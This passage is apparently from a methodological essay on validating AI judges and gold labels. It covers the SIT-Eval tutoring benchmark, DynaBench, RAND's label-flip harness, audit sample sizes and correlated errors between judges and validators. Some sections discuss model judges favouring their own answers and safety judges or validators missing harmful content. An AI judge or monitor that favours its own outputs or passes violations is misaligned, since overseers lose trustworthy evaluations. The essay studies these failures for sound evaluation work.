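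Two exchanges in the paper's examples make the labels look less certain, though. In the printed benchmark conversation, where Claude was the tutor under test, the student also panics at turn 6 and correctly suggests that there are five parts. The tutor confirms this, says that the $100 is divided into five equal parts, and asks what each part is worth. The judge passed this reply on rule 1. The golden reply at turn 6 similarly confirmed a nervous guess and set up the next step, but its label is "violates rule 1". The benchmark reply reveals at least as much, since it also names the division that the student has to do.

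The full wording of rule 1, which is in the project's code repository, may separate the two cases. If it doesn't, either the judge was too lenient here or the golden label is too strict, and some of the 490 disagreements may be about what the rule means rather than a clear error by the judge or in the label.

The benchmark scores also show that the 22% false rejection rate from the golden dialogues can't apply unchanged to the benchmark. At that rate, a flawless tutor would be expected to score about 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full prompt scored 82%, give or take a point over five runs, even though it was not flawless. The mix of rules may explain part of the difference. The benchmark's overall score weights the 12 rules equally, while the golden dialogues may test hard ones more often, such as rule 1, which is the target in four of the ten turns in the printed example.

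The mix can't explain the judge's accuracy on rule 5, which was below 80%. GPT-5 scored 98% on that rule with the short prompt, so the judge can hardly have rejected many of its good replies. Suppose the judge was just as unlikely to reject the golden replies that followed rule 5, and that these were half of the total. Then nearly all its errors were false acceptances, and it passed almost four in ten of the replies written to break the rule, so GPT-5's 98% is weak evidence that it followed the rule. If the judge instead rejected many of the golden replies that followed the rule, its error rate on golden replies is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary ones. The paper doesn't show which happened, because it gives only overall accuracy for each rule, not separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

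### Claude as student, tutor and judge

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the student's messages, wrote the tutor's good and bad replies, and judged them. It was also one of the tutors in the benchmark, and came first.

The simulated student has a known weakness. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real tutoring conversations and found that models only prompted to play a student did poorly. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that random actions make conversations abrupt and that they haven't tested how realistic the result is. In the printed benchmark conversation, a student who was stuck at turns 8 and 9 gives the correct final answer at turn 10. The tutor asks to see the working and fails rules 11 and 12, though many teachers would have asked the same thing. The golden dialogues use the same kind of student, so this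 weakness does little to make the test a worse guide to the benchmark, but it limits what either can show about tutoring children.

The overlap between the generator and the judge is a more serious problem for the gold labels. If Claude misinterprets a rule, it may write a reply based on that misinterpretation and then approve it for the same reason. The label and the verdict would then agree, but both would be wrong. The human audit is the only safeguard against this.

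The paper instead raises the risk of self-preference, where the judge might be more lenient with Claude than with other tutors. It cites two reassuring findings from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025): strong models are usually right when they prefer their own answers, and reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. But Chen and colleagues had models choose between two answers, one of them their own, which is a different task from checking a rule. They also found that when a model's own answer is wrong, stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to prefer it. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer, chose its own solution in 86% of the cases where that solution was incorrect and the other was correct.

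Pombal and colleagues studied yes-or-no verdicts on single rules, and the models they tested included this one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how often a judge passes an answer that fails a rule, and divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 without reasoning, which shows no self-preference, and about 1.6 with reasoning. With reasoning, the model made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them favoured its own answers. So the remedy that the SIT-Eval paper relies on may not work for this judge. On medical conversations, where the rules were less clear-cut, the model scored itself about 1.5 points too high out of 100, relative to how it scored other models and to a majority vote of five judges.

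*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found little sign of this bias. Judges from two model families, one of them Anthropic's Sonnet 5, graded both families' answers against a rubric, and their average scores for the two families differed by at most 0.012. The experiment used only one model from each family, so it can't rule out the bias in general.

Mussabayev and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash re-judge the benchmark conversations of what they call the top two tutors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (GPT-5 with the short prompt had scored 75%, above Gemini's 73%.) Claude stayed ahead, by 84.3% to 79.0%. They write that this preserves "the original 5-point gap", but their tables show an original gap of 9 points in the main run and 11 over five runs. When the judge changed from Claude to Gemini, Claude gained about 2 points and Gemini 6 to 8, so the lead shrank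 by about half. Self-preference in either judge would produce that pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is no more neutral towards Gemini 2.5 Pro than Claude is towards itself.

The re-judging also did not test the gold labels, because Gemini judged only the benchmark conversations. Nobody reports how it would have scored on the golden dialogues, or whether its judgments would have differed from the same 490 labels.

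## DynaBench and other audits: what hand-checking a sample establishes

SEQUOR's paper reports only that somebody inspected some of the gold answers. The audit of DynaBench, a dataset from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, is easier to assess because Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) report in *DynaGuard* how many labels they checked, how they chose them and how often people disagreed with the labels. They built the dataset to train and test *guardian models*, judges that flag a company chatbot's replies when they break the company's rules.

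### How DynaBench got its labels

People wrote about 500 rules, such as "Do not give discounts", used three chat models to expand the list to 5,000, and removed the ambiguous ones. Hoover and colleagues combined the rules into 40,000 policies. Two small OpenAI models then wrote conversations between a customer and a company's chatbot. Each prompt specified whether the chatbot should follow or break the rule, and whether the customer should behave normally or try to trick the chatbot. Some prompts asked for a chatbot that breaks the rule while following part of it or coming close to following it.

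So far this resembles SEQUOR's method, but the labels come from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, rather than from the instruction. GPT-4o checked each dialogue against one rule at a time. A dialogue got the label FAIL if the chatbot broke any rule and PASS otherwise. Checking every rule makes sense for long policies, because a chatbot told to follow one rule may break another by accident. Checking them one at a time also makes labelling easier than judging, since the judge under test gets the whole policy at once.

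The label is now a model's judgment, though, and it can be wrong even when the generator followed its instruction. Small error rates also add up across rules. If GPT-4o wrongly reports a violation for 1% of rules, nearly 10% of dialogues that break no rules under a ten-rule policy will be labeled FAIL. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o's judgment contradicted the generator's instruction, a count that would have been easy to compute and could have warned of labeling errors.

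### 743 dialogues, 55 disagreements

For the audit, Hoover and colleagues picked 743 training dialogues, 399 labelled PASS and 344 labelled FAIL, deliberately favouring hard ones. The median policy in the sample has 10 rules and the median conversation has 6 turns, compared with 4 rules and 2 turns in the whole training set. Three annotators divided the dialogues, so one person read each. They checked every rule against every reply, about 60 decisions for a typical dialogue, and agreed with 688 of the labels (92.6%) and disagreed with 55.

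The error rate in the whole training set is probably lower, because most of its dialogues are easier, but we can't tell from this sample by how much. The 55 disagreements also aren't all label errors. A person making 60 decisions will sometimes make mistakes, and with only one reader per dialogue, nobody else could catch them.

The paper's main text gives the result as a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.85. Kappa corrects agreement for luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from two raters who hand out labels at random, each in their usual proportions, then

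κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two labels are about equally common here, so chance would give agreement of about 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.926 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.85.

For testing a judge, it matters which labels are wrong, and kappa is almost blind to that. The paper doesn't break down the 55 disagreements by label, but three possible breakdowns give the same figure:

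| Where the 55 disagreements fall | PASS labels disputed | FAIL labels disputed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on PASS labels | 13.8% | 0% | 0.85 |
| 28 on PASS, 27 on FAIL | 7.0% | 7.8% | 0.85 |
| All on FAIL labels | 0% | 16.0% | 0.85 |

If the annotators were always right, a flawless judge would appear to have a false rejection rate of 14% in the first case and a false acceptance rate of 16% in the last.

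Such lopsided errors occurred in *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether an AI agent's actions obey policies such as a $500 limit on transfers. Claude Sonnet 5 and a rule-checking program both labelled the training records. On the 3,036 records that the program could decide, the two agreed 93.7% of the time, and the published counts give a kappa of 0.86. But in 180 of the 191 disagreements, the program labelled the action a violation and Claude labelled it compliant. Claude missed 16% of the actions that the program labelled violations and flagged only 0.6% of those it labelled compliant.

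Hoover and colleagues compare their agreement score of 0.85 with the 0.72 reported for WildGuard, an older safety dataset, and take the difference as a sign that their labels are reliable. But the WildGuard figure is a Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, and it measures agreement on a different task, recognising refusals. The comparison therefore doesn't show which dataset has more accurate labels.

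### The 25 test items

For each of DynaBench's 543 test items, a person wrote a short description of the conversation and of exactly how the chatbot breaks or keeps the policy, and a model helped turn it into dialogue. In one item, a gym's chatbot must not reveal members' appointment times. It refuses a direct question, but the user then asks for morning slots if a named member is training on a certain day and afternoon slots otherwise, and the chatbot's offer reveals whether the member is training that day. This violation is planted, but it is much subtler than one a generator is likely to produce when told simply to break the rule.

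Several annotators labelled a sample of 25 test items. They agreed with one another every time and with the dataset's label 96% of the time, so they must all have rejected the same one label. One error in 25 is compatible with a true error rate from 0.7% to 19.5%. The audit of the training set was 30 times as large, but the guardian models' published DynaBench scores all come from the test set.

### Audits of other datasets

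PolicyGuardBench pairs records of an AI agent's actions on websites with policies such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) labelled some pairs by hand, then had GPT-oss-120B imitate the human labels on the rest. People reviewed the cases where its label was uncertain. In a separate check, people labelled 287 pairs afresh and agreed with 89.8% of the existing labels. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to ambiguous policies and to records that need specialist knowledge to interpret. They don't say which label the disagreements affected.

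This audit shows a limit to what the benchmark can measure. A person acting as the judge would score about 90%, and PolicyGuard-4B, the small judge that Wen and colleagues trained on the same kind of labels, scores 90.1%. A higher score might only mean that a model shares GPT-oss-120B's tendencies.

Shang and colleagues found another problem when they used the benchmark's 12,000 test pairs. The information shown to the judge was enough to decide the answer in 4,847 of them. It supported the label in 4,640 of these and contradicted it in 207, or 4%. Many of the other pairs lacked the information needed. The team also found 49 pairs in groups with identical inputs but conflicting labels. Each such group contains at least one wrong label, and a short program can find these groups without a human reader.

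For their own test set, Shang and colleagues had one model write requests designed to produce either a violation or a compliant action, and an agent that hadn't seen the policy responded. They labeled each case by what the agent did rather than by what the request was designed to produce. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed each label, a program checked it, and a person reviewed it. The team discarded any case that failed a check instead of correcting its label. Of 2,160 candidates, 1,374 remained after these checks and after balancing the two labels.

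A reviewer who couldn't see the labels then judged 100 of the remaining cases, 50 with each label, and agreed with the labels on 98. The reviewer disputed 2 of the 50 violation labels, which fits a true rate of 1% to 13%, and none of the 50 compliant labels. The 98% applies only to cases that had survived the earlier checks, so it doesn't estimate how often the pipeline labels a case correctly before those checks.

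*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of public comments on US federal regulations, is a useful contrast because its audit addressed a different question. Models did the labelling at every step, for example deciding whether two comments make the same point. One annotator saw the model's label for about ten items from each of eleven steps and judged whether it was right. The annotator confirmed 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. The paper's main text gives the sample as 50 labels per step, which would total 550, but the appendix reports 104 in total.

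| Labels audited | Who proposed them | Did the reader see the label? | Disputed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench, training | GPT-4o, one rule at a time | not stated | 55 of 743 | 5.7–9.5% |
| DynaBench, test | people, with model-written dialogue | not stated | 1 of 25 | 0.7–19.5% |
| PolicyGuardBench | GPT-oss-120B, imitating people | "independent" re-annotation | about 29 of 287 | 7–14% |
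| AgentPolicyForge, test | Claude, then program and human checks | no | 2 of 100 | 0.6–7.0% |
| DOCKET | several models | yes | 5 of 102 | 2–11% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well when errors are rare, and they account only for sampling error. The fourth column is not a sound basis for ranking the datasets, because DynaBench's sample was unusually hard, AgentPolicyForge's had been cleaned beforehand, and DOCKET's annotator only had to approve or object.

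### When the reader sees the label first

A reader who is shown the label judges whether someone could reasonably defend it, rather than whether the answer breaks the rule. In a borderline case either label may be defensible, so the reader approves whichever one is shown.

Readers who expect a violation also look harder for one, which was the worry about SIT-Eval's experts. If a conversation is labeled as fine, they have little reason to do more than read it quickly. Agreeing with the label is also less work than objecting, especially if readers have to explain their objections.

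Suppose 10 labels in 100 are wrong. A blind reader who catches nine of them reports 91% agreement, while a reader who sees the labels and misses half of the wrong ones reports 95%. Blind reading can also understate accuracy, because the reader's own mistakes count against correct labels. In practice, the true share of correct labels may well lie between the agreement rates from the two methods.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for judges that apply written policies to images, used both methods. When people gave their own answers without seeing the benchmark's labels, they matched those labels 88% of the time on one part and 90% on the other. When annotators saw the labels and judged whether each was reasonable, they approved 95% on both parts.

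DOCKET offers a similar comparison for the model that decided whether two comments make the same point. The annotator who saw the model's labels confirmed 7 out of 7, but a blind check of 52 pairs found 86.5% agreement. This difference is weak evidence that seeing the labels raised agreement, because if the true rate were 86.5%, all seven labels would still be confirmed 36% of the time.

Mussabayev and colleagues say their experts checked that SIT-Eval's student and tutor messages "match their intended prompts". That is hard to do without seeing the prompts, so the experts probably knew the labels when they found the low error rate.

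### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a share *p* of the labels is wrong and an auditor reads *n* answers drawn at random. The chance that every one of them is correctly labelled is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean sample is good evidence that the error rate is lower than *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

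The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. Excluding a given rate *p* requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) clean answers, rounded up.

| Answers read, all correctly labelled | Error rates up to this remain possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Checking enough answers by hand to rule out a 10% error rate takes at most an afternoon. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes ten times as many answers, and more if the check finds a single error.

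GPT-oss-120B rejected 11.5% of the SEQUOR answers written to satisfy their constraints, and wrong labels might explain this. Ruling out an error rate that high takes a check of 25 answers from the satisfying half, with no wrong labels found. SEQUOR describes its hand-checked sample as a "subset", which could be smaller or much larger than that. If Canaverde and colleagues read 20 answers, ten from each half, and found no errors, up to 26% of the satisfying labels could still be wrong. If they read 300 from the satisfying half and found no errors, wrong labels could explain hardly any of the rejections.

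Checking a small sample is also a weak test of whether labels are accurate enough. While developing DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues checked 40 labels after each revision of their pipeline and stopped after four rounds, when people agreed with at least 90% of the labels. A pipeline whose labels are right only 85% of the time would pass such a check about one time in four. The later audit of 743 labels is much better evidence.

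### Errors that come together

When an audit does find errors, the same reasoning gives a range instead of an upper limit. SIT-Eval's experts found 11 noisy items among 1,292, or 0.85%. If the items were independent, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.5%.

But the items came from only 100 dialogues, about 13 from each, and one misunderstanding early in a dialogue could cause errors in several of its items. If the 11 errors were in 11 different dialogues, the narrow range is about right. If they were all in one, the experts found one bad dialogue in 100, and the share of bad dialogues could be anything from 0.2% to 5.4%. The paper doesn't report how the errors were spread across dialogues.

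Statisticians handle this with a *design effect*, the factor by which clustering shrinks a sample's effective size. For clusters of *m* items it is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the items in a cluster are, from 0 (no more than items from different clusters) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). With *m* = 12.92, SIT-Eval's audit is worth this much:

| ρ | Effective number of items | 95% interval for the error rate |
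|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,292 | 0.5–1.5% |
| 0.1 | 590 | 0.4–2.0% |
| 0.5 | 186 | 0.2–3.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1–5.2% |

At the top of the widest interval, 5.2% of labels are wrong. If every error were on a tutor's reply, about 330 of the 3,145 labels would be wrong. That would still leave at least about 160 of the judge's 490 disagreements with the labels as the judge's own errors. However, the reviewers could see the labels as they checked them, so they may have missed further label errors.

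Shang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting cases rather than actions. The 100 cases in their blind review contained 322 separate actions, but the reviewer gave one verdict per case, and they reported the result as 98 out of 100.

Errors can also cluster by constraint. SEQUOR has two answers written to satisfy each constraint, one from each generator, and if a constraint is impossible to satisfy, both are mislabelled. Suppose an auditor reads 100 such answers and finds them all correctly labelled. The 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 3% if the answers cover 100 constraints, but nearly 6% if they cover 50 and the two labels for each constraint are always both right or both wrong. Reading one answer for each of many constraints is therefore better than reading several for each of a few.

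### An audit for 2,000 gold answers

A set like SEQUOR's, with 500 constraints and 1,000 answers under each label, would need an audit of about 400 answers. The auditor first sorts the constraints into the four types that SEQUOR collected: numbers, style, format and language. For each type, the auditor then draws at random 75 answers labelled "satisfies" (300 in all), where slips are more likely, and 25 labelled "violates" (100 in all). No constraint appears twice under the same label, so each type must have at least 75 constraints. If the audit finds no wrong labels, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% for the "satisfies" labels, 3% for the "violates" labels, and 4% for the "satisfies" labels of any single type.

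Readers get the task, the constraint and the answer in random order, without the label or the name of the generator. They choose between "satisfies", "violates" and "can't tell". Forcing a choice between the first two would hide constraints that have no clear meaning. In *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting private information, two reviewers read each of 400 documents, 20 from each kind of communication, and recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's.

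A second reader is worth adding because people often disagree, and one reader's ratings can't show that. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes an audit of a model that judges whether search results are relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. The 300 sampled results received 900 blind ratings, three each on average, and the raters were unanimous on only 118 results. A further blind rating settled 178 of the rest, and the last four had too little evidence to decide. In the SEQUOR audit, a third reader would likewise settle disagreements without seeing the label.

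The readers need testing too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image datasets, gave its annotator 400 images to label and mixed in 20 hidden repeats and 30 images whose correct label was already known. The repeats show whether a reader is consistent, and the known items show how often the reader misses a wrong label or disputes a right one. In a test of constraints, the known items can be answers with word limits or banned words, because a program can check those. With 50 repeats and known items added, two readers spending a minute on each answer would need 15 hours in total.

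Suppose the results for the answers labelled "satisfies" look like this:

| Constraint type | Share of all constraints | Read | Wrong label | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 30% | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| Style | 35% | 75 | 9 | 12% |
| Format | 20% | 75 | 3 | 4% |
| Language | 15% | 75 | 0 | 0% |

Weighting each constraint type by its share of the full set gives an error rate of 9.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%. The unweighted rate, 24 errors in 300 answers, is 8%, which is too low because language constraints make up a quarter of the sample but only 15% of the full set. The relevance audit in *Dear Algo* needed the same correction because it sampled 4% of the results judged irrelevant but only 0.3% of those judged relevant.

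If the readers also find 1 wrong label among the 100 violating answers, the audit's pooled error rate is 25 in 400, or 6%, which is not the rate for either half of the gold set. The auditors should publish the counts for each label and type, including the splits and the "can't tell" verdicts, so others can calculate the rates they need. They should also report how many answers they discarded and how the judge did on those, because removing every answer people found doubtful makes the test easier for the judge.

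## RAND's Judge Reliability Harness: rewriting an answer until its label flips

The generators in SEQUOR and SIT-Eval wrote their good and bad answers separately. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, start instead from one answer whose label is already known and have a model rewrite it until the opposite label applies. RAND released their program, the harness, as free software in February 2026. Its "label flip" test works like this:

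1. The tester supplies existing answers, the requests that prompted them, and a label for each.
2. A generator rewrites each answer so that it clearly violates the rubric (the written standard that the judge applies) or otherwise reverses the label. It keeps the topic and overall structure.
3. A second model, the validator, checks that the rewrite has its intended label.
4. A person may accept, edit or reject the rewrite. Rejected items drop out.
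5. The judge reads what remains, and the harness counts how often its verdict matches the flipped label.

According to RAND's *User Guide*, a tester can switch off the human review, and the harness then accepts every item as it is. If the tester has no labels for the original answers, the judge under test can supply them. A good score then shows only that the judge is consistent with itself.

### Changing as little as possible

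Suppose a shop's chatbot must never promise a refund, and it replies, "I can't promise a refund, but I've sent your photos to the returns team." A rewrite might read, "I can promise a refund, and I've sent your photos to the returns team." Changing those few words flips the label, because the reply now breaks the rule.

Two replies written from scratch will usually differ in many more ways than an answer and its rewrite. The reply meant to break the rule may come out longer, breezier or ruder, and a judge could then score well by treating breeziness as a sign of a violation. Rewriting removes many, but not all, of these incidental cues. If another model wrote the original, the rewriter's style may mark the altered answers. A rewrite can also contradict itself, for example by promising a refund and then adding that the returns team will decide.

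The method can also produce wrong labels, because a rewrite can contradict the original answer without breaking the rubric. RAND's *Reliability Tests* page describes the label flip as a rewrite that logically contradicts the original, with instructions to invert its factual claims. But "I can't promise a refund, and I haven't sent your photos to anyone" contradicts the original and still promises nothing. The problem is worse with a 100-word limit, because a rewrite can reverse every claim in an 80-word reply and still be 80 words long. The standard instructions therefore suit rubrics about what an answer asserts or helps with, and a tester with a rule about length or format would have to write new instructions.

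The idea of building a bad answer to test a judge is a few years old. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 hand-curated pairs in which one output follows an instruction and the other doesn't but may look better. For some of the pairs, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model answer a closely related but different instruction, so the bad output was a polished answer to the wrong request and no model had to fail on purpose. On the adversarial pairs, judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon did worse than chance, and the best judge, based on GPT-4, was well behind human experts.

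*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to RAND's method. Its benchmark, FBI, makes answers worse in one respect at a time, such as factual accuracy, reasoning or instruction following. Judges often failed to detect the drop in quality.

### Half right on FORTRESS

Dev and colleagues ran the label flip on two safety benchmarks. HarmBench labels each answer by whether it violates safety policies, and FORTRESS tests how well models resist misuse that threatens national security or public safety. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers, and Gemini 3 Pro validated the rewrites. The four judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They also received unaltered answers and paraphrases, for which the label should stay the same.

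| Average share of verdicts matching the label | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered answers | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrased answers | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Answers rewritten to flip the label | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Worst and best judge on the flipped answers | 53.3%, 80% | 30%, 70% |

Dev and colleagues nonetheless call the judges robust on both benchmarks. Their comparison is with PERSUADE, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6, where the judges' averages over all the tests ran from 37% to 53%. "Robust" is hard to reconcile with the label flip on FORTRESS, where the judges did no better than chance and had their lowest average of the benchmark's eight tests.

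Dev and colleagues say they took only ten answers from each benchmark, but the HarmBench scores include 53.3%, which is impossible with ten answers. The HarmBench percentages fit 15 answers. If there were 15, the judges must have got 8, 9, 9 and 12 right to match the published mean, range and standard deviation. On FORTRESS, with ten answers, they must have got 3, 5, 5 and 7 right. Each judge's lowest score across all the tests shows that the 3 belongs to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from 11% to 60%, and seven out of ten with 40% to 89%, so the test can't establish which judge is better.

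The judges' results on the unaltered answers help explain their averages. On FORTRESS, a judge that agrees with 83% of the original labels will match 17% of the flipped labels if it repeats all its verdicts after the rewriting, and 83% if it reverses them all. The judges' average of 50% is halfway between the two. On HarmBench, the corresponding limits are 32% and 68%, and their 63% average is near the top. Most of the HarmBench shortfall therefore seems to have existed before the rewriting, because the judges already disagreed with many of the human labels.

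The HarmBench baseline is doubtful because Llama 4 Maverick matched the label on only 38% of the unaltered answers but on 93% when the harness scattered extra spaces through the text. Extra spaces should not make a judge more accurate, so the tests may have used different answers, or something may have gone wrong in one of them. The other three judges average 78% on the unaltered answers.

On FORTRESS, either the judges missed about half of the flips or many of the rewrites didn't flip the label. The paraphrase test gives some reason to suspect the rewrites. Paraphrasing shouldn't change an answer's label, yet agreement fell from 83% to 57.5%, while layout changes lowered it by at most 11 points. The new wording may have confused the judges, but a safety-trained rewriter may also have toned down harmful answers whenever it rephrased them, which would produce wrong labels in both tests. Dev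 and colleagues publish only a combined score for the two directions of flip. Separate scores would help to distinguish these explanations, because toning down should prevent flips from harmless to harmful but not the reverse.

Human reviewers, by contrast, checked every rewrite for both benchmarks and found nothing to edit. Their result has no sampling error, but it depends on how well they read. The review screen also shows the intended label, which could have influenced their judgment.

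Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Claude agreed with seven of the FORTRESS labels and Gemini with three, so the two judges gave opposite verdicts on at least four of the ten answers, and one of them was wrong each time. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a separate audit against 6,642 human-verified labels, concludes that safety judges don't reliably measure how well models withstand attacks. It attributes this to the usual ways of validating judges, which don't account for how much the text changes with the model under attack and the attack method. I would read the FORTRESS result differently if it rested on 200 answers, but ten justify little more than running a larger test.

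### Generators that will not misbehave

AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A judge reads a transcript of everything the agent did. Dev and colleagues took 16 transcripts, two from each of eight categories of harm, and had GPT-4o edit them both towards violating the rubric and towards satisfying it. A planning model chooses which of the agent's messages to change, and an editing model rewrites them one by one, using a running summary to keep the transcript coherent. A verifier can then confirm the result.

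People had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to violate the rubric, but in only 2 of the 16 meant to satisfy it. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4o's safety training.

That is probably right, but the harness's design also contributes. According to RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide*, when the goal is a passing transcript, the harness can return the original unchanged if it already passes. Some of the passing transcripts may therefore have contained no model edits that could go wrong. The reviewers were also making the transcripts more realistic, so 14 in 16 does not mean that 88% of the labels were wrong.

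Without the review, the test could have counted GPT-4o's mistakes as the judge's. If GPT-4o had left 8 of the 16 "violating" transcripts harmless, a flawless judge would have accepted those 8 and appeared to have a false acceptance rate of 50%.

In SEQUOR label errors were likelier among the satisfying answers, but here they were likelier among the violating ones. Which side to worry about depends on what the constraint asks of the generator:

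| Constraint | Likely failure | Label more likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use no word longer than nine letters | The generator slips while trying to obey | "satisfies" |
| Never help with fraud | It refuses to break the rule, or breaks it only mildly | "violates" |
| Include a voice that is "unethical, no bounds" | It declines to supply the voice | "satisfies" |
| Answer in Dutch | It seldom fails in either direction | neither |

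If a model refuses to write answers that break a rule, testers can start with answers that already break it and have the model repair them, a task that safety training helps with. Someone still has to find and label real violations to start from.

The judges did fairly well once people had corrected the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning had often contradicted its scores.

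| Judge | Violating transcripts falsely accepted (of 16) | Satisfying transcripts falsely rejected (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |

Dev and colleagues also combined judges in threes. If three judges with GPT-4o's error rates made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would get about one of the 32 transcripts wrong. The best trio got three wrong, the same as GPT-4o alone. Either the judges tend to make the same mistakes or some of the labels are wrong.

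### Why a second model's approval is weak evidence

The validator may also make the same mistakes as the judge. Gemini 3 Pro approved the rewrites that Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged, and if both misread the same answers, the check will miss the errors that matter most.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors when the judges choose the better of two answers. The correlation is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if both always fail on the same items. Across ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, the mean was 0.206. By the design-effect formula for clustered samples, ten such judges provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent ones.

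A correlation of 0.21 is probably too low for RAND's set-up. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations among leading models, with 0.40 between Gemini models on one dataset and 0.32 on a safety dataset. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked all four judges from the label-flip experiment whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. The errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60.

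To see what this does to a test, suppose that the validator and the judge each misread a share *e* of the rewrites, and that their errors have correlation ρ. The judge's error rate is then *e*(1 − ρ) on the rewrites that the validator read correctly and *e* + ρ(1 − *e*) on those it misread. With *e* at 10%:

| Correlation | Judge's error rate where the validator was right | Judge's error rate where the validator was wrong |
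|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.21 | 7.9% | 29% |
| 0.40 | 6% | 46% |
| 0.60 | 4% | 64% |

The validator discards good rewrites that it misreads, and these are the ones the judge is most likely to get wrong. If the validator's errors and the judge's have a correlation of 0.40, a judge with a true error rate of 10% will be wrong on only 6% of the correctly labelled rewrites that remain. The validator also lets through failed rewrites that it misreads. The judge makes the same mistake on 46% of those, and the tester counts each of these mistakes as a correct verdict. SEQUOR's objectivity filter, which kept constraints that three models agreed about, has a similar weakness.

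Retrying makes wrong labels more likely to be accepted. The harness writes essays for each score on PERSUADE's scale and tries again whenever the validator finds that an essay missed its target score. If every essay misses its target and the validator wrongly approves one miss in ten, a wrong label has a 27% chance of being accepted within three attempts.

The judges matched the intended score on 68% of these made-to-order essays, but matched the human score on only 37.5% of the unaltered student essays. This gap is what we would expect if models agree more often with labels that another model has approved. The made-to-order essays may also be clearer examples of each score, so shared errors between models may not explain the whole gap.

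FORTRESS doesn't fit the pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with fewer of the labels there than any other judge did. Ten answers are too few to conclude much from that, and Gemini 3 Pro may not have checked all of them. When Gemini 3 Pro raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini replaced it as validator and so checked its own rewrites. Dev and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The correlations come from other tasks, and Hossain and colleagues say they haven't tested the filtering of model-written data. Part of the correlation also comes from items that are hard for every leading model. When the researchers allowed for this, the correlation among leading models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.19 on the other. For a validator, though, the cause makes little difference, because a test that has lost its hardest items is too easy whatever made them hard.

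Choosing a validator from another company doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Gemini models, and Kohli found that pairs from the same company were only slightly more alike than pairs from different companies. Even a different type of system may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models also make correlated errors.

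Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07 on one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets and 0.17 on their safety dataset. But the small models chose the right answer only about two-thirds of the time, so as validators they would approve many failed rewrites and discard many good ones. Adding more validators also has limited value. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

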